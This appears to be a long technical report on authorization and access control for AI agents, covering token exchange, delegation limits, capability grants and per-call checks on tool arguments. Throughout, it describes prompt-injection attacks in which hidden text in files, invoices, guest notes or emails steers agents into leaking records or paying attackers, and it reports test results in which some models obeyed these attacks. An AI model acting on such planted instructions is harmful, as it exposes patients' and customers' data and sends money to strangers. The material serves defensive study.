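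CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) distinguishes agents that run from start to finish without a user from agents that act with a user's identity and intent. An agent of the first kind, such as one that produces a nightly payroll report, should use its own identity with narrow rights. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, advise against giving such an agent a fixed API key, because the key typically lasts a long time, is hard to replace and doesn't identify its holder. They recommend giving each agent a unique identifier and short-lived credentials.

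### A medical assistant that could read every record

The security company Quarkslab built a medical assistant to demonstrate the user-driven case. Patients log in to a website and ask a chatbot about their health. The chatbot's model, Claude 3 Haiku (a small model from 2024), can call a tool that takes a patient number and returns that patient's history. The tool uses the application's database access, which covers every patient, and doesn't check who is logged in.

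The testers logged in as patient 1 and asked for another patient's history by number, and the assistant supplied it. They then added to its standing instructions that it could access only the logged-in patient's records, and the same request failed. But the assistant still disclosed patient 2's record when the testers gave it an HTML file about a diabetes study with a hidden comment asking for that patient's full history.

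Checking the logged-in patient's own rights is enough to stop this attack, because he both supplied the file and received the record. This is true even though the hidden comment makes the attack look like a content-driven case.

Quarkslab put that check in the tool. Before fetching anything, the tool compares the requested number with the one in the user's login session, which the model can't change, and refuses if they differ. The hidden comment then failed even with the original, weaker instructions.

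The repaired tool can still access every record and checks the patient's rights in its own code. Developers who keep a shared account must write a similar check into every tool, and a single omission brings the problem back. If the tool instead calls a records service with the patient's token, the service can apply the same rule as when he logs in directly. Neither arrangement protects the patient from a stranger's document that tells the agent to fetch the patient's own record.

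### Exchanging one token for another

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard also known as RFC 8693, define how a program can trade one token for another. Suppose the finance manager asks the office agent to summarise this week's invoices:

1. She signs in, and the agent receives a token that identifies her.
2. The agent sends this to the authorization server as the *subject token*, together with an *actor token* that identifies the agent. It also names the service it wants to use and the permissions it wants.
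3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for her. Her token can contain a "may_act" field that names the agent for this purpose.
4. The server issues a new token for the invoice service.

The new token could contain the following:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.wholesaler.example",
  "aud": "https://invoices.wholesaler.example",
  "sub": "finance.manager@wholesaler.example",
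  "act": { "sub": "https://office-agent.wholesaler.example" },
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "nbf": 1796378400,
  "exp": 1796378460
}
```

The top-level "sub" field names the manager as the subject, and the "act" field names the agent as the current actor. The last two fields make the token valid for 60 seconds, as in one of the standard's examples. The invoice service can check that the manager may read invoices and that this agent may act for her, and it can log both names.

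Jones and colleagues call this arrangement *delegation*. If the token lacks the "act" field, the arrangement is *impersonation*, and the service treats the agent as the manager. An agent that sends no actor token can only get an impersonation token. Even when the agent sends one, the authorization server decides whether the new token will name both parties, so a team should inspect the tokens it receives.

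The exchange solves the problem for the sales assistant. If she asks for a payment, the authorization server can refuse to issue a payment token. If it issues one anyway, the payment service can detect that the subject has no right to pay.

The standard leaves some important decisions to whoever runs the authorization server. It doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. It also doesn't link the two tokens after the exchange, so revoking the manager's original token doesn't necessarily cancel tokens that the agent obtained with it.

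Services also differ in how they represent the agent. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds no consistent profile across the common token formats and proposes one. Until services agree on one, a company may have to rely on its own conventions and can't assume an outside service will read the "act" field.

### When every credential check passes

Suppose the manager asks the agent to pay the invoices that are due, and one of them contains hidden text that gets the agent to pay a stranger. The agent's payment token names the manager, who may make payments, and the agent, which may make them for her. The token has the right audience and scope and has not expired, so the payment service accepts it and sends the money.

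A better token of this kind would not have helped, because everything in the token is true. The log also accurately records that the agent made a payment for the manager, but it omits that a stranger's text prompted the payment.

Nik Kale, an engineer who works on agent identity standards, describes a similar attack in SC Media's *After the identity fix*. A user asks for a summary of a PDF, and hidden text in it makes the agent change a customer's email address and trigger a password reset, which nobody asked for. This happens even though the credentials are narrow and short-lived and the record of who delegated what to whom is intact.

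People who favour identity-based remedies can reply that an attacker gets only what the token allows. Jones and colleagues themselves recommend limited scopes and lifetimes against the abuse of delegated rights. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to email her salary information to an outside address. The assistant tries to fetch the salary, but a control outside the model refuses because the task allows only reading the calendar, so the attack fails even if nobody recognises the invitation as malicious.

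This reply is right about tasks that need little authority, but it is weaker for tasks that need dangerous authority. For example, the office agent can pay from the company's account even if it has only the rights its Friday task needs.

Scopes can be more precise than "may pay". Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, lets a program ask for structured permissions that describe a particular transaction. In another example from Surapani and colleagues, a user wants the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The agent may spend up to $1,500 on that trip and finds a flight for $847. The limit would block a $5,000 fare, but a hostile web page could still steer the agent to a $1,400 one. Surapani and colleagues also found no standard way to carry limits like these from the user's request to the payment.

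A short token lifetime helps less than a narrow scope in these cases. It mainly helps if someone steals the token, or if an agent tries to use it after the task ends. An agent that reads a hostile invoice can make the payment within seconds, while its token is still valid. Kale, too, wants companies to keep the identity controls and add checks on whether the user asked for the action.

### An invoice that passes through two agents

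Credentials become harder to manage when one agent hands work to another. In the invoice attack that Surapani and colleagues describe, the user wanted a summary, which requires only read access. The agent that read the mail passed a stranger's payment request to a finance agent without passing on the read-only limit, and the payment went through.

The read-only limit disappeared because the user had only implied it, and the first agent left it out when summarising the task for the second. Surapani and colleagues call the general difficulty the *transitive delegation problem*, in which each agent passes on authority with less and less of the context that justified it.

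None of the simpler credentials would reliably have stopped the payment. If the finance agent uses a service account, that account can make payments. If it uses the token of a user who is a finance manager, that token also allows payments. If it exchanges the user's token for a new one, the authorization server may grant the wider scope, because the standard doesn't forbid it.

Token exchange can at least record the chain. The token names the finance agent as the current actor and can list the mail agent inside that entry as an earlier one. But Jones and colleagues specify that a service must not consider earlier actors when it decides on access. The payment service therefore can't refuse a request on the ground that it came through an agent whose job was to read mail. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, add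 that the standard has no interoperable rules for preserving and validating such a chain over several exchanges, and propose some.

Current platforms don't reduce permissions by default when one agent calls another. On Amazon Bedrock Agents, according to Surapani and colleagues, the calling agent uses its service role's permissions rather than a reduced set of the permissions the user delegated. MCP's authorization rules cover the step between a client and a tool server, but don't reduce rights from one agent to the next.

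### Rights that can only shrink

The remedy is to record the limits outside the model and ensure that each handover can only remove rights, not add them. *Macaroons*, a type of token that predates AI agents, work this way. A holder can add a restriction, such as an expiry time or a single permitted recipient, before passing the token on, and no later holder can remove it. The service that finally receives the token must be able to interpret the restrictions, which is difficult if the agents and services belong to different companies.

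Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, has a gateway compute each agent's rights at every handover. A scope S consists of the permitted resources R, the permitted types of action A, the permitted classes of data D, and a set X of actions that an agent may not combine in one session. When agent pᵢ receives work from pᵢ₋₁, its scope becomes

S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)

where S_role is the most that the agent's job ever allows. The symbol ⊓ combines two scopes as follows:

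S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The gateway allows an action only if both scopes permit it and neither prohibits it. In the invoice example, the user's task allows {read} and the finance agent's job allows {read, pay}. Their intersection is {read}, so the gateway refuses the payment regardless of what the two models have written to each other. If the user had asked the agents to pay the invoices, the intersection would have included pay, and this rule would not have stopped a payment to a stranger.

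The design also gives each session a budget for things such as irreversible actions and handovers, and what earlier agents have used counts against later ones. Muruaga proves that, under these rules, the resources an agent can reach never increase from one handover to the next. They may stay the same, because an agent whose job covers everything the previous agent could do will receive all of that agent's access.

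Prohibiting certain combinations of actions addresses a problem that narrow permissions do not. Reading a confidential document and emailing an outsider may each be legitimate, but together they can leak the document. The gateway records which types of action the session has included and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden combination. It also compares each action with a task description declared before the session started.

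Muruaga tested the handovers in 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, and the gateway gave the expected answer in all of them. The larger tests used the public benchmarks InjecAgent, a collection of injected attacks on agents that call tools, and AgentDojo, which simulates work in an office, a bank, a travel agency and a chat service. In AgentDojo, Muruaga assumed that the attacker had complete control of the model, and inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the first legitimate one.

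| Attack | Succeeded without the design | Succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, stealing data (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulation, such as adding a false calendar entry | 90.5% | 12.1% |

These results mostly measure the forbidden combinations and the comparison with the declared task. They are weak evidence about chains of agents, where the main support comes from the proof and the 99 scenarios. The 60.4 per cent is the share of harmful actions that the agent could take in a single step within its scope. Checking the type of action can't stop these, and the design leaves checks on a call's values to other tools.

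The attack success rates of zero depend on a complete list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list for InjecAgent, the success rate of data-stealing attacks rose from 0 to 39.9 per cent. An attacker could also read a document in one session and send it in another, because the gateway's memory covers only one session.

The gateway takes less than a quarter of a millisecond for 99 per cent of decisions, not counting the model or the network. The larger drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks. Over 949 AgentDojo runs, the share of tasks completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved high-impact actions, and by 13.9 when nobody could approve them. With approval, the completion rate did not fall for travel tasks, but it fell by 13 points for chat tasks.

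### Cancelling a task and everything below it

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on delegation. In its main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract, and the agent gives the formatting to a second agent. The contract contains a planted instruction for the second agent to send all restrictive covenants to an outside address.

In one design, each agent holds a grant, which is a capability kept by a monitor outside the model. The grant lists the holder, the purpose, the kinds of data the agent may move, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send data to, and how many further delegations are allowed. When one agent delegates to another, the monitor checks that the new grant allows nothing that the old one doesn't. For example, if a formatting agent's grant only lets it send text back to the user, it can't send anything to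 an outside address or create another agent that can.

Cancelling a grant also cancels every grant made from it. Ordinary token exchange doesn't do this, so if a user stops a task while a second agent is waiting in a queue, that agent may later start work with a token that is still valid.

The researchers built 45 attacks from five office workflows. The monitor refused all of them and allowed all 45 matching legitimate actions. As the researchers acknowledge, this mainly confirms that the monitor follows its own rules, because every attack involved an action outside the agent's grant or relied on a cancelled grant. They also gave the injected text to two small open models. The models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, and the monitor blocked it each time. Stronger models might propose fewer such actions, but the monitor's decision doesn't depend on the model.

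A more demanding test let agents talk to one another over several turns and retry after a refusal. Without the monitor, 38 of 45 attacked runs leaked data. With it, 9 of 45 did, and the agents still completed all the legitimate tasks.

All nine leaks came from the code-review workflow, where the agent's legitimate job was to write a comment that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that grants alone can't prevent this. Their monitor doesn't examine the content of a message, so if it allows a harmless comment, it must also allow one that contains a secret when the agent, purpose, data labels and destination are the same. The GitHub attack also ended at a destination that outsiders could read, a pull request on a public repository.

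In a separate set of 26 attacks, a monitor that blocked any message containing the secret stopped every leak, but it also blocked four of five legitimate tasks. The grants and a much simpler fixed list of permitted destinations each let three attacks through. In ten other cases, an agent acted after its task had been cancelled or sent the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination. The grants stopped all ten, and the list stopped none.

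### Who writes the first grant

Both designs enforce whatever limits they receive at the start. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside destination to the first grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, although the monitor worked as before. Other mistakes, such as leaving out permission to send, blocked legitimate work instead.

Writing that first grant is still largely up to each company. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to turn an agent's task into a list of permissions, but their draft doesn't cover the method. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft, according to the draft's status page, so this may change. Tran-Truong and colleagues use a template for each workflow and recommend requiring the user's confirmation or a company rule to add any new outside destination.

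The wholesaler could have one template for summarising invoices, which wouldn't allow payments, and another for paying them. The manager would choose between them before the agent opened the mailbox. A supplier's message could still mislead the agent while it summarised invoices, but it couldn't switch the agent to the payment template.

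## Removing the choice of resource from the model

At the wholesaler, the template for paying invoices lets the agent make payments, but the model still writes the payee's account number. In most tools, the software likewise fixes the kind of action and the model fills in the customer, account or file. If a stranger's text can influence that value, one remedy is to stop having the model supply it.

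Baig and colleagues built and tested this remedy for a hotel-management system in which many hotels, called *tenants*, share one database. Three of the four researchers work for the company that runs the system, but they also report considerable evidence against the remedy.

### When the hotel number is valid but wrong

A conventional tool for this system would have the signature `get_reservations(hotel_id, limit)`. The server checks that the user may see the hotel and then returns its reservations. This is safe with an ordinary client program, because an outsider can't change the hotel ID without changing the program or stealing a credential. But a language model chooses the ID after reading its context, which may include text from outsiders.

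Baig and colleagues describe what such an agent can reach as

Reachable(p) = ⋃ { Rows(t) : t ∈ E(p) }

Here p is the user, E(p) is the set of hotels she is entitled to see, and Rows(t) is the set of records for hotel t. The union contains the records of all her hotels, whichever one she is working on.

Suppose a regional manager is responsible for three hotels with 800, 2,500 and 40,000 reservations, and asks her assistant about the smallest. The task needs at most 800 records, but the agent can reach all 43,300, about 54 times as many. If a hostile guest leaves a note that steers the model to the largest hotel, the server's check passes because the manager is allowed to see that hotel. A receptionist who can see only one hotel doesn't have this problem. In the system that Baig and colleagues studied, most users had access to few hotels, so the risk came mainly from the people who managed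 many.

### Taking the number out of the tool

The repair changes the tool, the credential and the database query:

1. The tool becomes `get_reservations(limit)`. No tool has an argument that selects a hotel.
2. The server reads the user's hotels from an access token that the company's identity provider has signed. It ignores anything else in the request that claims to identify her.
3. Software below the tool adds the hotel restriction to every query.

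An attacker who controls the model completely still can't make it ask for a particular hotel, because a well-formed call has nowhere to put the number. Forging the credential doesn't work either. The deployed server rejected tokens that the researchers had altered, left unsigned or extended to cover every hotel. (They didn't test whether it accepts a valid token.)

The restriction belongs below the tool because a developer working with dozens of tools and many tables may forget the filter in one query, which would expose other hotels' records without causing an error. Baig and colleagues describe two ways to prevent this. In the stronger one, the tool server's database account can read only filtered views of the tables, and the database rejects any query for the tables themselves. In the weaker one, all queries go through a single module that adds the filter, but code that connects to the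 database another way can read everything. The company uses the weaker version because the stronger one requires changing its production database. An automated analysis of the server's code found no tool that bypassed the module.

A query that combines tables needs a filter on each table. In the hotel system, a reservation can point to a guest record that another hotel created, and in the worst case 15.72 per cent of rows did. A query limited to one hotel's reservations could therefore return names and phone numbers from another hotel's guest list.

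The wholesaler could treat payments the same way. It could offer `pay_invoice(invoice_id)` instead of a tool that accepts an account number, and have the software look up the bank details in a supplier record that the agent can't edit. Hidden text in an invoice could then no longer get the agent to send money to a stranger's account. It could still get the agent to pay the wrong invoice, because the model still chooses which invoice to pay.

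### The experiment

Baig and colleagues ran 373 trials in which an agent worked on a hotel task. The user was entitled to three hotels and was working in one. The agents got one of three set-ups:

- The tool had a hotel argument, and the server checked it against the user's entitlement.
- The tool had no hotel argument, and the server used the hotel set for the session.
- The tool had the argument, and a standing instruction told the agent never to retrieve another hotel's data.

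The trials used four kinds of request: a harmless control; a plausible business request, in which the user said she was preparing a comparison and wanted the same figures for a second hotel; an imitation of a privileged system command; and an instruction hidden in a guest note that the tool returned. A trial counted as a leak if the tool server's log showed that a tool had returned another hotel's records, whatever the agent told the user.

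The eight model configurations were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, three versions of GPT-5.6 and two small open models, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. Some used the tools through MCP and some through a command line. In all 27 cases where the researchers compared the two routes, the server made the same decision for both.

The table shows leaks when the tool had a hotel argument:

| Model | Business request | Business request, with the written rule | Imitation system command | Instruction in a guest note |
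|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | Not tested | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | Not tested | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Two small open models | 2 of 2 | Not tested | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Total | 26 of 41 | 0 of 33 | 37 of 66 | 9 of 66 |

In the 41 trials with the business request and no written rule, agents requested the other hotel's data 26 times, and the server supplied it every time. In the other 15 trials, the GPT-5.6 models declined to request it. Several of the agents that did request the data had noticed the problem. One asked the user to confirm that she had clearance but included the other hotel's figures in the same answer.

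When the tool had no hotel argument, it never accepted a call for another hotel in 56 trials of the business request, although agents visibly tried in 24. Leaks still occurred in 12 trials because the test left the scope where agents could rewrite it, so a real system has to protect the scope cryptographically.

The 33 trials with the written rule also produced no leaks, though that result is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 10 per cent. Claude's leaks fell from 18 in 18 trials to none in 18. The GPT-5.6 models had already refused without the rule, so their 15 trials provide little evidence of its effect. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini, which had obeyed every imitation system command, were not tested with it. The rule also leaves the server unchanged, so any call a model makes for another of the user's hotels will still succeed.

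### How far the results go

The 26 leaks are less alarming than they sound, because the business request came from the user, who was entitled to see all three hotels. If she was preparing a comparison, the agent was right to fetch the figures. Baig and colleagues count these trials as leaks because the session was meant for one hotel. They chose an ordinary request to show that neither the server's check nor a filter for suspicious text can determine whether the user should have the data in this session.

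The hidden guest note is closer to the content-driven case. It caused 9 leaks in 66 trials, all with Gemini.

Baig and colleagues also report no leaks in 108 trials of the two injection attacks when the tool had no hotel argument or the agent had the written rule. They take this as evidence that the interface resists injection. But those trials used only Claude and the GPT-5.6 models, which also refused both attacks in all 56 trials with the argument present and no rule, so these trials don't show that removing the argument helped. The case for removing it rests instead on how the tool works and on the 56 trials of the business request. The experiment had only three harmless control trials, all with Claude, so it can't show whether agents still finish their normal work without the hotel argument.

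The deployed system is also weaker than the one in the experiment. The experiment limited each session to one hotel, whereas the company's tokens list every hotel the user may see, and its server applies the whole list. For the regional manager, the difference is large:

| Design | Records the agent can reach |
|---|---|
| The model names the hotel, and the server checks it | 43,300 |
| No hotel argument, and the token lists all her hotels | 43,300 |
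| No hotel argument, and the token covers only the hotel she is working in | 800 |

The middle design still prevents mistakes in individual tools from exposing other users' hotels, but it doesn't stop an agent from reading the wrong one of the manager's own hotels. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee applies only to her entitlement as a whole. They add that the log records which tables a query touched but not which hotels it covered, so an investigator couldn't tell whether the agent had chosen the right hotel.

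To get the 800, someone other than the model has to choose the hotel. The manager could pick it from a menu, and the application could then request a token for that hotel alone. Baig and colleagues suggest a tool that lists her hotels and a server that checks the selection. But if the model makes the selection, an outsider can again steer it to any hotel on the list.

### Tasks that need several tenants

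A manager who compares two hotels needs access to both, so a token for one would block her. She could select both in the menu and receive a token that covers those two but not the third. If she needs only monthly totals, the company could build a tool that calculates them for all her hotels and returns no guest records. Both options require developers to anticipate the kind of task.

The problem gets harder when several agents share the work. Suppose one agent has a token for the first hotel, another has a token for the second, and a third agent combines their reports. Gallo (2026), in *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis*, proposes a rule for such meeting points. If step e follows from several earlier steps, its authority C(e) must satisfy

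C(e) ⊆ ⋂ C(p), for every step p that leads directly to e

In the example, {read hotel 1} ∩ {read hotel 2} is empty, so the third agent may write up the figures it has received but can't query either hotel. If it needs to, somebody has to authorize the combination as a separate, recorded step. Even if the other two agents started from the same manager's request, that doesn't restore rights that either one has given up.

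This would prevent an agent from quietly collecting the rights of every agent that sends it a message, but it would also add an approval step to many legitimate tasks. Gallo's proof assumes that the system records every relevant cause of an action and checks every protected action. The first assumption is hard to meet when the system includes a model, because any sentence in the model's context may have influenced a call.

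### What the filter costs the database

Restricting a session to a list of hotels is also slower than restricting it to one. To prevent the tool from controlling the restriction, the database has to compare each row's hotel number with a list stored for the session. The obvious ways of writing this comparison put the hotel column inside a function, which prevents the database from using the column's index to find the matching rows directly. One such query, for three hotels, took 5.8 seconds on the largest indexed table. It took 0.1 seconds after Baig and colleagues turned the list into a small temporary table and joined it to the main one. This works only if the hotel column has an index, and about a fifth of the tables the tools could query had no such index.

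The company's weaker version instead writes the list of hotels into each query. With three hotels, the query took 0.45 seconds, compared with 0.07 when the hotel filter was the only condition. Most of the difference came from another condition, which excludes deleted records and had no suitable index. Between 10 and 15 hotels, the database switched to a different search method, and the time jumped from about 1 second to 10. The query form for the stronger version took 1.5 seconds with 20 hotels, so in this system the safer design was also faster.

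The server opens a new database connection for every request, because a reused one might still carry the previous user's scope. Opening the connection added 0.64 seconds, though the route included a private network link that would make it slower than usual. All the figures come from one live system. Baig and colleagues expect that an index would fix most of the delay, but they could not test it.

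### Giving the agent capabilities

Removing an argument works when the software can determine the right resource without the model. In many tasks, though, the model has to choose among several files or records. Capabilities, Hardy's solution for the compiler, can limit that choice. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), by Semgrep, which makes code-security tools, argues that an agent should receive a capability to "read this specific document" rather than access to the user's whole Google Drive.

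In Semgrep's example, a user wants a summary of quarterly reports. The agent asks for permission to read one folder for a limited time and receives a token, which it includes in each call. One of the reports contains an instruction to delete all files. If the agent tries to delete them, the server refuses because the token permits only reading.

This limits the damage well, but the token is broader than Hardy's capability. It covers the whole folder, and each call contains a file path, so the model can still name any report in that folder. The agent itself also requests the token, so Semgrep has the server grant only the requested access that company policy also allows. That policy has to be narrow if the agent may already have read something hostile.

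A model can't hold an unforgeable reference, because it only produces text. The runtime can hold the references instead and give the model labels such as "file 1", much as Unix gives a process the number of an open file. If the model invents a label, it matches nothing in the runtime's table.

### Two files and one wrong label

Suppose the wholesaler's finance manager asks the agent to answer a supplier's question by writing in file 1, which the supplier can read, and to record in file 2, the firm's private notes, that the firm will pay at most €14 a unit. She gives the agent permission to write to both files. The supplier's message contains a hidden instruction to put any price limits in the reply.

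| What the model tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Write to the payroll file by name | Impossible, because the tool accepts only labels |
| Write to "file 7" | Refused, because the table has no such entry |
| Write the answer to file 1 | Succeeds, as the manager intended |
| Write "at most €14" to file 2 | Succeeds, as the manager intended |
| Write "at most €14" to file 1 | Succeeds, and the supplier learns the limit |

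In the last row, the model used one valid label where the manager meant the other. The references stopped the supplier from reaching the payroll file, but the task needed both files to be available. This is an example of the limit that Rajani and colleagues proved for deputies that already hold a reference.

In *Confused deputy*, a mailing-list post, Karp (2026) asked whether anyone had proved that capability systems rule out confused-deputy attacks. William Leslie replied that a deputy can still be confused if it keeps its capabilities in a map and lets the client choose one. An agent's runtime does nearly the same thing when it lets a model that has read a stranger's message choose a label.

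Mark Miller, who co-wrote "Capability Myths Demolished", answered that a deputy is safe if it identifies resources only by capabilities. He added that many normal deputies don't meet this condition, though most of them are not vulnerable. An agent that has read the supplier's message doesn't meet the condition, because ordinary words in the message can affect which label the agent picks.

The wholesaler could split the task between two runs of the agent. One would read the supplier's message and have access only to file 1. The other would have the price limit and file 2 but never see the message. This prevents the leak, since neither run has both the secret and a way to send it to the supplier. The split wouldn't work if the answer to the supplier depended on the private notes.

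In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) add a check on where the values in a tool call came from. For each call, a policy engine outside the model issues a signed token for one action on one resource. In their banking example, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and works once. They point out that the token isn't enough if an attacker can change the payee in an otherwise legitimate payment, so the engine also refuses a payee that appears only in untrusted text.

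They tested the design on the AgentDojo benchmark:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without the design | Attacks that succeeded with it | Change in tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | Down 3.1 percentage points |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | Down 7.2 percentage points |

The benchmark tested the tokens and the other checks together, so it doesn't show how much the tokens contributed. Some attacks still worked on GPT-4o, both here and on a second benchmark. They either were meant only to produce a misleading reply, which needs no tool call, or used values that the policy had failed to mark as sensitive or untrusted. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao have not yet tested the design against attackers who adapt to it.

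Their check on values would not stop the leak to the supplier. The €14 limit and the reference to file 1 both appear in the manager's own request, so neither value comes only from untrusted text. The supplier influenced how the model combined them.

### Why an MCP handle is not a capability

The handles in the July 2026 revision of MCP, such as the identifier of a shopping basket, look like capabilities. In *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, Alexander (2026) gives the example of several agents researching products for one order, who should share a basket but each need their own browser. Under the old protocol, the agents could either share a session, including both the basket and the browser, or have separate sessions with separate baskets. With handles, the agent in charge can give them all the same basket and let each open its own browser. Model Context Protocol (2026) found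 that this works better than hidden session data, because the model can see the handle and pass it between tools.

In a capability system, holding the handle would be enough to use the basket. The Model Context Protocol's security rules forbid a server that uses authorization from treating possession of a handle as authentication. The protocol recommends storing the basket under both the handle and the user's ID, which the server takes from a verified token. If somebody else presents the handle, the server should refuse.

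The main reason is that a handle is text and gets copied. Alexander expects handles to end up in chat logs, in prompts for other agents and perhaps on other users' screens. He compares them to the ID in a Google Docs address, which anyone may find in a browser history. The document stays private because Google checks who is asking for it. By contrast, MCP's Python software kit accepted the protocol's old session IDs without checking that they came from the same user, so anyone else with a valid login could take over a session whose ID had leaked.

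Servers without authentication have no user to check, so they have to accept a handle from anyone who has it. Model Context Protocol advises these servers to make handles hard to guess and to limit their lifetime. Alexander recommends at least 128 random bits.

Advocates of capabilities object that checking the user brings back the problem with the hotel number. Suppose the regional manager has a basket open for each of her three hotels. If an outsider steers her agent to the wrong basket, the server accepts the order because both the handle and the user are genuine. Semgrep argues more generally that access control based on identity can't limit a right to one purpose.

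MCP's rule stops a stranger who has copied a handle from using it, while a table of references for each task limits which baskets the manager's own agent can use. A server can apply both by accepting a handle only if the user is allowed to use it and the application has assigned it to the current task. MCP treats a handle as an ordinary string and has no standard way to record that assignment, so developers have to build one themselves.

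## Checking each tool call before it runs

When a tool argument can't be removed and the model has to write its value, other software can still decide whether to allow the call.

### Three checks on one payout call

Suppose an online shop has an agent that reads its mail and can change the bank account that receives the shop's takings. The genuine account is acct_MERCHANT_001. A stranger's email, written like a routine finance update, gets the model to produce this call:

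`update_payout_account(account="acct_ATTACKER_999")`

Software can check the call in three ways:

| Check | Condition for passing | Result for this call |
|---|---|---|
| Tool exposure | The agent has this tool | Passes, because the shop gave the agent the tool for genuine changes |
| Argument type check | The account number is text in the right form | Passes, because the attacker's number is well formed |
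| Per-call authorization | This agent may set the payout account to this value | Fails, if the only approved account is acct_MERCHANT_001 |

The first two checks are still useful. Limiting tool exposure, which Mellafe Zuvic calls "capability gating", prevents an agent from changing the payout account with a tool it wasn't given, and a type check catches many of a model's ordinary mistakes. But an attacker who wants the money will supply a valid account number, and only the third check compares that number with information the attacker didn't write. Mellafe Zuvic argues that without the third check, the untrusted model supplies both the action and the authorization for it.

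### What three frameworks do by default

Many developers rely on agent frameworks for the code that carries out tool calls. In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit looked for a deterministic check that runs after the model produces a call and before the call takes effect, examines the actual argument values, and refuses the call if anything goes wrong.

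| Framework | Version audited | What the code does with a call |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | Commits 00ad96c and bdb323e | Looks up the tool by name, usually validates the form of the arguments, and runs the tool |
| LlamaIndex | Version 0.14.23, commit 520aa4e | Confirms that a tool with that name exists and runs it with the model's arguments |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | Commits 0b4961f and f54c9e6 | Limits the agent to a fixed list of actions and to what its Stripe key permits, then forwards the model's values |

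LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit don't check the values in a tool call by default. LangChain lets developers attach callbacks, which are functions that run at set points, but developers can't rely on a callback's return value to block a call. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex sends an error message back to the model and raises no security alert. Stripe's toolkit forwards values such as the amount, the customer and the web address a buyer returns to. A restricted Stripe key can block a whole type of operation, but it doesn't check individual transactions.

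Mellafe Zuvic also ran the payout call through LangChain, using real LangChain tools and an imitation of the merchant's system, with the model's output fixed so that the test would give the same result each time. LangChain's normal code changed the account to the attacker's, and a companion test with LlamaIndex showed the same gap.

One person did this source audit, and it doesn't report a specific vulnerability in any of the products. The frameworks leave it to developers to add authorization. LangChain, for example, has optional middleware that asks a person for approval. The audit didn't cover Stripe's remote tool server, which may have further checks. *Delegation Without Trust* independently reached the same conclusion about LangChain and LangGraph by a different method.

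There is little evidence on later versions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), published in November, still describes framework defaults as lagging, but it relies on the June audit. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (2026), published the same month, reports tests of a LangChain agent whose record of permitted file paths was part of the application's own tool state. A team can test its own version by sending a well-formed but forbidden value through the agent's normal code, with a mock service in place of the real one.

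### A five-stage check

Mellafe Zuvic proposes a remedy called ScopeGate, a function that runs between the model and the tools. It receives the tool's name, the arguments and some context from the application, and compares them with a policy that the operator has written. It works through five stages and stops at the first failure:

1. **Scope.** Refuse the call if the policy doesn't list the tool.
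2. **Authorization.** For each argument that has a list of allowed values, refuse the call if the value isn't on the list.
3. **Money ceiling.** If the tool moves money, refuse the call unless the amount is a finite number from zero up to the ceiling.
4. **Idempotency.** If the policy requires an idempotency key for a tool with side effects, refuse the call when the context has none. (Such a key lets a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.)
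5. **Default deny.** Allow the call only if it has passed every stage, and treat any error in the function itself as a refusal.

The payout call passes stage 1 because the policy lists the tool. It fails stage 2 because the only allowed account is acct_MERCHANT_001, so the tool never runs. A refund to an approved customer would reach stage 3, which would stop it if the model had written €4,000 and the limit were €100.

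Stage 2 checks only the arguments that have a list, so the operator has to make sure the policy covers every argument that needs restricting. If the policy restricts the account but not the return address, the function accepts any return address. The ceiling applies to each call separately, so forty refunds of €99 could all pass unless something else keeps a running total. An approved value can also be wrong for the task, as when the wholesaler's agent pays the wrong approved supplier.

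Developers can put the function inside the application, in a separate program on the same machine, or in a central gateway. In each case, it checks only the calls that pass through it. If the agent can also run commands on a machine that holds the payment key, it may be able to call the payment service directly, without being checked.

### Tests of the check

Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 fixed ways to get an unauthorized call past ScopeGate. They included invisible characters, lookalike letters, values of the wrong type, misspelled tool names and strange amounts. The function allowed none of them.

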